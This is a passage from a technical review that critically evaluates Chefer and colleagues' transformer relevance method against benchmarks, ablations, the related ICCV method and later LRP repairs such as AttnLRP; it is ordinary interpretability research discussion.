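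For text, Chefer and colleagues used the Movie Reviews task from ERASER, a benchmark in which people marked the passages that support each answer. They trained BERT on 1,600 reviews to tell positive from negative ones and tested the explanations on 200 others. Each method selected its 10 highest-scoring tokens, then 20, and so on up to 80. These selections were scored by token-F1, which combines precision (the share of selected tokens that lie in marked passages) with recall (the share of marked tokens that the method selected). Their method scored highest at all eight token counts, although no method scored above about 0.25.

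Scores on this test are low partly because the annotators marked whole sentences. If they marked 300 tokens in a review and a method selected 10 of them, precision would be perfect, but recall would be 3 per cent and F1 only 0.06. Chefer and colleagues point out that marking whole sentences also favours partial LRP, which highlights both positive and negative words in the same sentence. A class-specific method should leave out the words that support the other class, and it loses recall for doing so. Rollout did poorly because it mostly highlighted the separator token, which isn't part of the review.

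A more basic problem is that annotations mark the object, which may not be what the network used. For the classifier that recognises ducks by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly against an outline of the duck. A map that ignored the network and traced the duck would score perfectly. The test is therefore least reliable for networks that use the wrong evidence, which are the ones people most need explanations to find.

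Large objects also make the task easier, because a blob in the middle of the picture would overlap well with many of them. The box around the object covered more than half the picture in 2,892 of the 5,000 ImageNet images that Englebert and colleagues sampled. They left these images out of their pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest point falls on the object. On the rest, Chefer and colleagues' method succeeded 77 per cent of the time with ViT-Base, so it does more than mark the centre of large objects.

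Chefer and colleagues anticipate criticism of their tests and reply that researchers have no agreed definition of relevance. They write that it isn't clear whether a map should cover the whole object or only the few regions that determine the label. They call their approach "mechanistic" and say they aim to do well on the field's accepted benchmarks. This is a reasonable argument for reporting several tests, but it doesn't make a segmentation score evidence of faithfulness, which someone checking a model for bias needs.

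### Two objects in one picture

The main evidence that the maps depend on the class is a set of pictures, including one of a dog and a cat and one of an elephant and a zebra. Chefer and colleagues used every method to make a map for each animal. Of the older methods, only GradCAM gave different maps for the two animals, which Chefer and colleagues found unconvincing. Their own method highlighted the animal they had asked for. The supplement has two more pages of such images. All are selected examples, and Chefer and colleagues don't report how often their method fails on such images.

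The grid pointing game turns the same idea into a score. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) describes a version that joins four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid and checks whether the map for each class falls in that class's quarter. A map that ignored the class would peak in the same quarter every time, so it would be correct for only one of the four classes.

In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) report grid scores of 50 to 55 per cent on four vision transformers for a method they call Chefer-LRP. Multiplying the input by its gradient, one of the simplest methods, scored 30 to 33 per cent. These results suggest that Chefer-LRP does separate classes, though far from perfectly. However, it is unclear which method they ran. They cite the CVPR paper but describe weighting attention maps by their gradients, which is closer to a simpler method that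 Chefer, Gur and Wolf published at ICCV later in 2021.

### How fair the comparison was

GradCAM did surprisingly badly in these tests, possibly because of how Chefer and colleagues adapted it. The classification head uses only the [CLS] token from the transformer's final output, so the gradients for all the patches are zero and that output can't replace GradCAM's stack of feature maps. Chefer and colleagues instead took the [CLS] row of block 1's attention map and treated the heads as the stack, which they call the best way they found. This version uses the same row as raw attention but does worse on every measure in both tables, so the gradient weights seem to have made the map worse.

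Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, call this adaptation a heuristic and warn that a comparison with it tests only one version of GradCAM. They count well over 100 plausible ways to apply GradCAM to a single ViT-B/16. For the same image and class, some versions highlighted the object, some highlighted the surroundings, and some produced maps that looked almost inverted. Intermediate layers often gave more convincing maps than the last layer. Of the 175 papers they examined, only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that justified it. In the breast-scan study by Poolpol and colleagues, a version of GradCAM based on patch tokens was one of the two best methods. Chefer and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence against GradCAM in general.

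The LRP baseline may also be at a disadvantage because it gives every pixel its own score, while the other maps are smooth enlargements of a 14×14 grid. Chefer and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. *Playing the network backward* (2026) averaged every map over the same 16×16-pixel cells and found that this brought the leading methods' pointing-game scores closer together.

Rollout has a different disadvantage because it receives no information about the class. Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this can matter by averaging the maps of a gradient-based form of rollout over all classes. Averaging worsened the deletion score from 0.336 to 0.409, close to plain rollout's 0.413. This suggests that part of the lead of class-specific methods over rollout comes from access to the class rather than from better tracing of information through the network. A user who wants to explain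 a particular class should still prefer the class-specific map.

Besides attention flow, Chefer and colleagues left out Shapley-value methods (which average a feature's effect over many combinations of other features) and methods that explain a prediction by perturbing the input. The amount of computation was again a reason, which is understandable with 50,000 images. Englebert and colleagues later tested several perturbation methods, including RISE (2018), on their smaller sample. With the mean-colour fill on ViT-Base, RISE's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for Chefer and colleagues' method. So at least one omitted method was competitive, though it needed 4,000 masked copies of each image.

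The paper reports no error bars. This matters little for the masking test, which uses 50,000 images. Each image's score lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of a difference between two methods is at most about 0.3 percentage points, and even the one-point lead over rollout is unlikely to be due to chance. The film-review test uses only 200 reviews, so small differences there are less reliable.

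Using only one network for images and one for text is a bigger limitation. Rollout came close to the new method in Chefer and colleagues' masking test. But in Englebert and colleagues' test, also on ViT-Base, rollout's insertion and deletion scores differed by only 0.02, about what a random ranking would give. The two studies used different measures, and perhaps different trained weights, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. Later benchmarks cover more networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), for instance, tests 13 methods on 8 networks with the same images and settings.

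Englebert and colleagues also tested stability, which Chefer and colleagues did not. They made slight random changes to each image and measured the largest resulting change in the map. Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.75 on ViT-Base, compared with 0.14 for rollout, and 1.02 on DeiT, a similar network. The method can therefore produce noticeably different maps for two almost identical photographs.

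### A test with known part importance

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids several of these problems by using computer-generated birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The researchers can remove a part cleanly and measure how much the network's score for the species falls to estimate that part's true importance. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so incomplete birds are within the training distribution.

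They grade explanations on three properties. Completeness is high if the highlighted parts are enough for the network to recognise the bird and the map leaves out irrelevant parts. Correctness measures whether the map ranks the parts in order of their true importance. The contrastivity test is like the dog-and-cat test, but with a known answer. They generate maps for two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture, and check whether each map favours the pair that species shares.

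Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Chefer and colleagues' CVPR method on ViT-B/16 had the second-highest overall score, behind BagNet, a network designed to be easy to explain. Chefer and colleagues' method therefore did best among those that explain an ordinary trained network. Hesse and colleagues caution against direct comparisons between different types of explanation, and their simple artificial birds are very different from photographs. Still, this result is stronger evidence of faithfulness than the original benchmarks, because it comes from an independent group and doesn't depend on masks unfamiliar to the network or on people's judgments about which evidence is right.

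Every method tested was weak on correctness. The maps were fairly good at finding the important parts but did not reliably show which mattered most. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) also keeps its altered images similar to those the network was trained on. It ranked 23 methods and found that the sign of a score matters more than researchers had assumed. Chefer and colleagues' method discards negative values before it produces a map, so it cannot use that information.

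## What happens when parts of the method are removed or replaced

Benchmarks compare whole methods, so Chefer and colleagues also ran an ablation study to see which parts of their method are responsible for its scores. They changed one part at a time and repeated the segmentation test and the masking test for the predicted class.

| Version | Pixel accuracy (%) | mAP (%) | mIoU (%) | Positive (lower is better) | Negative (higher is better) |
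|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention map in place of attention gradient | 77.66 | 85.66 | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Block 1 only | 78.32 | 85.25 | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Block 11 only | 60.30 | 73.63 | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 |

The single-block versions keep both relevance and gradients but don't multiply across blocks. Block 11 of ViT-Base, counted from the output, is the second block an image passes through, and its map is by far the worst. This is probably because the map shows only what the [CLS] token received from the patches in that block and misses everything that reached [CLS] in the next ten. Using only block 1, the last block, lowers mIoU by only two points, even though it leaves out the other eleven.

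### Where the gain comes from

On every measure, the block 1 version beats raw attention, partial LRP and the adapted GradCAM, which also use block 1. Chefer and colleagues conclude that their method's advantage comes mostly from combining relevance with attention gradients.

The paper's numbers support a weaker conclusion, that multiplying across blocks matters about as much as the change within block 1. On mIoU, raw attention scores 46.37, partial LRP 57.94 and the block 1 version 59.93. Partial LRP uses relevance from the same block without gradients. Going from partial LRP to the block 1 version therefore adds 1.99 points, and going from block 1 to all twelve blocks adds another 2.02. In the negative masking test, the same two steps add 1.94 and 1.73 points.

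Rollout is harder to beat in the negative test, where it scores 53.1. The version that uses only block 1 and the version without gradients both score lower, so the method needs both the gradients and the other blocks to beat rollout.

The ablation doesn't include a version without the normalisation, so it doesn't show whether the correction for skip connections and matrix products improves the maps. It also has no version that keeps the gradient and drops the relevance. The masking scores cover only the predicted class, but the gradient probably matters most when a user asks about a different class.

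### Replacing relevance with attention

The same three researchers turned that last version into a separate method, which they published at the conference ICCV later in 2021. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply the attention gradient by the attention map itself. For one block, the CVPR and ICCV methods compute

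$$\text{CVPR:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_h(\nabla A \odot R)^{+}, \qquad \text{ICCV:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_h(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}.$$

The ICCV method combines blocks by starting with the identity matrix, M = I, and updating it at every attention layer from the input onward:

$$M \leftarrow M + \bar A M = (I + \bar A)\,M,$$

where $\bar A$ is the block's matrix from the ICCV formula. After twelve updates, M is a product of twelve matrices, each with the identity added, just as in the CVPR method. On a ViT the two methods therefore differ only in whether R or A multiplies the gradient.

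The ICCV paper repeats the masking test on ViT-Base. Its results and the earlier ones cover four ways of filling each block's matrix:

| Contents of each block's matrix | Positive | Negative | Negative minus positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone (rollout) | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 |
| Attention × relevance | 18.23 | 52.88 | 34.65 |
| Attention × gradient (ICCV method) | 17.32 | 54.61 | 37.29 |
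| Relevance × gradient (CVPR method) | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 |

Adding relevance to the attention map widens the gap by 1.6 points, while adding the gradient widens it by 4.2. Once the gradient is included, multiplying it by relevance or by attention gives nearly the same gap. The gaps are also close for true-class maps, at 38.95 points for the ICCV method and 39.00 for the CVPR method. The gradient seems to account for most of the improvement that the CVPR paper credits to combining gradient and relevance.

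The algebra suggests why relevance is so easy to replace. Applying the rule for matrix products to O = AV, and leaving out the halving, gives the relevance of an attention weight. The chain rule gives its gradient:

$$R^{A}_{km} = A_{km}\sum_l v_{ml}\,\frac{R_{kl}}{O_{kl}}, \qquad \nabla A_{km} = \sum_l v_{ml}\,\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial O_{kl}}.$$

The relevance is the attention weight times a sum that resembles the gradient. Both the sum and the gradient weight token m's values by how much each entry of the head's output matters to the class. If the relevance of every output were the output times its gradient, this sum would equal the gradient and R would be A ⊙ ∇A. The ICCV formula would then average the positive part of the relevance, while the CVPR formula would use A ⊙ (∇A)².

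A squared gradient is never negative, so in that case the CVPR formula would count evidence against the class as evidence for it. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *AttnLRP*, describing the CVPR method as approximating a mean squared relevance, which is not the usual additive meaning of relevance. The CVPR rules differ from output times gradient in many layers, so the resemblance is only partial.

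### What removing LRP saves

The ICCV method is much easier to add to a network. It needs only a few hooks, pieces of code that save each attention map and its gradient as the network runs. LRP requires a custom implementation of every layer, as Chefer and colleagues point out. Zilliz's copy of the CVPR code defines 21 types of layer or operation, including separate ones for adding two arrays and for copying one. A new architecture must be rebuilt from these pieces before the method can explain it.

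The software in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that an automatic differentiation library already builds to compute gradients, so users don't have to rewrite the model. It still needs a propagation rule for each kind of operation.

LRP's scores can also depend on how a programmer writes a function, a disadvantage that better software cannot remove. The CVPR method, for example, halves the relevance at each multiplication. Computing the product of three numbers, xyz, as (xy)z therefore gives z half the relevance and x and y a quarter each, while computing it as x(yz) gives x half and y and z a quarter each. The gradient with respect to each number is the same either way.

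Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP is unnecessary even for transformers with only self-attention. They also tested VisualBERT, which processes image regions and words in one sequence, on 10,000 questions about pictures. The two methods again did about equally well, except that the ICCV method clearly led when they removed words. These results support their conclusion for masking tests. They did not repeat the ImageNet segmentation test, which would have compared the two methods' mIoU scores on ViT.

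The largest margins Chefer and colleagues report provide little evidence about LRP. They turned relevance maps from DETR, an object detector, into object masks for 5,000 photographs, and the ICCV method reached an average precision of 13.1, against 7.2 for the CVPR method. But DETR's decoder draws on the image through attention between two sets of tokens. The CVPR method has no rule for this, so they had to improvise by using only the last such attention map. The gap therefore mainly measures the value of the ICCV method's new rules for this kind of attention.

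### Two methods with the same authors and year

Later papers often call either method "Chefer", which makes their results easy to misread. The ICCV paper calls the CVPR method "Transformer attribution", while Ali et al. call the ICCV method "GAE". Ali et al. and Achtibat et al. both cite the ICCV paper as 2021a and the CVPR paper as 2021b, although the CVPR paper came first. The baselines can be confusing too, because the "LRP" column in the ICCV paper's ViT table repeats the CVPR paper's scores for partial LRP, not those for LRP carried back to the input.

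A method's formula identifies it more reliably than its name. A method that multiplies gradients by attention maps is the ICCV one, even if the text cites the CVPR paper. By this test, the "Chefer-LRP" of Wróbel and colleagues looks like the ICCV method despite its name. The FunnyBirds benchmark tested the CVPR method. Confusing the two probably matters little for masking tests on a ViT, where they score within 0.7 points of each other, but this may not hold for other networks or tests.

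### Repairing the propagation rules

Other researchers instead kept LRP and corrected its rules. Ali and colleagues, who include Lior Wolf, began with gradient × input, which scores each input by multiplying it by its gradient. Applied to one layer, it has the same form as the CVPR paper's general rule. Each output $y_j$, with relevance $R(y_j)$, passes $R(y_j)\,\frac{x_i\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i}{y_j}$ to each input $x_i$. The CVPR paper states that this rule conserves relevance, but that depends on how the layer's outputs scale with its inputs. Suppose that multiplying all the inputs by any positive number $c$ multiplies the outputs by $c^p$. By Euler's theorem, the terms $x_i\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ then add up to $p\,y_j$, so the layer multiplies total relevance by $p$.

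Linear layers without a bias, ReLU and addition all have p = 1 and conserve relevance. A product of two computed arrays has p = 2, which is the doubling that the CVPR paper's normalisation corrects. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Apart from a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero, scaling the inputs leaves the outputs unchanged, so p is close to 0 and nearly all the relevance disappears. Ali and colleagues derive the exact amount that remains:

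$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 survives.

Softmax has no fixed p, so the error in an attention head depends on the input. Ali and colleagues show that, under a simplifying assumption about averages, the head adds or removes relevance in proportion to the covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors. The network computes the scores from those same vectors, so this covariance is unlikely to be zero. Some heads will therefore count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

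Their fix treats the attention weights and the layer normalisation divisor as constants when computing the explanation. In code, this means blocking gradients through both, then running ordinary gradient × input. All the relevance in an attention head then goes to the values, whereas the CVPR method also assigns some to the queries and keys.

The proof about layer normalisation applies to the formula in the CVPR paper but not to Zilliz's version of the paper's code, which passes relevance through layer normalisation unchanged. This avoids the collapse but skips the redistribution between inputs that Ali and colleagues' rule would require when the mean is subtracted. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' approach left out the activation functions in the feed-forward networks, where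 LRP would also pass relevance through unchanged.

### How much the repairs help

Ali and colleagues tested their rules by starting with a blank input and restoring the most relevant parts first. The score summarises the probability of the correct class as parts are restored, so higher is better. The table shows three of their nine tasks: two sets of film reviews, and handwritten digits that a small graph transformer classifies from image patches.

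| Method | SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.324 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.358 |
| ICCV method | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| Layer normalisation rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.948 |

The combined rules beat the ICCV method on all nine tasks, so removing LRP can make results worse. Nearly all the improvement over gradient × input comes from the layer normalisation rule, and on IMDB the attention rule alone makes the score slightly worse.

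The CVPR method is missing from this comparison, which is unfortunate because its relevance pass already avoids the collapse in layer normalisation. The ICCV method's result of 0.821 on SST-2 can't replace the missing result because, although the two methods performed similarly on ViT-Base, Ali and colleagues used different networks, including a graph transformer with only two layers.

Conservation also explains less of the result than their theory suggests. On the digits, conservation failed completely for gradient × input, and the sum of its scores was almost anticorrelated with the network's output. Yet the method scored 0.942, compared with 0.948 for the repaired rules. It also beat the ICCV method on six of the nine tasks. The test depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a method can do well even when the sum of its scores is far from the network's output.

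The repair weakens the practical argument against LRP. It requires only a few code changes, and an explanation on SST-2 took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.016 for the ICCV method.

Achtibat and colleagues consider this repair incomplete because it stops relevance at the softmax instead of determining how to divide it there. For their method, AttnLRP, they derive separate rules for softmax, matrix products and layer normalisation. They report more faithful explanations than earlier methods on vision transformers and on language models such as LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. Their claim that all earlier attempts reused standard LRP rules is too broad, since the CVPR method changed the linear rule and added a normalisation.

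Achtibat and colleagues' stronger objection is that both of the 2021 methods score tokens but, unlike AttnLRP, cannot assign relevance to individual neurons, such as those in the feed-forward networks. In one example, they identified a neuron behind a language model's answer "Arctic", then changed the answer to "Desert" by disabling that neuron and activating another. Multiplying an attention map by its gradient provides no comparable way to find such a neuron, so LRP remains useful for this purpose even if it adds little to a heatmap.

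Chefer and Wolf themselves returned to LRP in *Revisiting LRP*, a paper at the 2025 machine learning conference NeurIPS with Yarden Bakish and Itamar Zimerman. A ViT adds a position vector $P_i$ to each patch vector $E_i$ before the first block. Earlier LRP methods kept only the patch's share of the relevance and lost the rest. The new rule recovers the position's share,

$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon},$$

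where $z_i$ is the sum of the two vectors and ε is again a small constant. The CVPR method doesn't have this particular leak, because it collects its scores at the attention maps and never has to separate the two vectors.

On DeiT-Base, a network similar to ViT-Base, *Revisiting LRP* reports a negative masking score of 54.97 for the predicted class, against 52.19 for AttnLRP, and raises mIoU from 50.1 to 51.4. Its vision tests don't include either of the 2021 methods. The CVPR method's mIoU of 61.95 is higher, but it was measured on a different network, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

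Like the CVPR method, the new method discards negative contributions before adding up the final scores. It also collects positive contributions separately at each layer. For a LLaMA 2 model that classified film reviews, this separate collection raised the score from 0.759 to 0.796 on a test like Ali and colleagues'. AttnLRP, the method that the positional rules were meant to improve, scored 0.779, so the rules would have done worse than AttnLRP without the separate collection.
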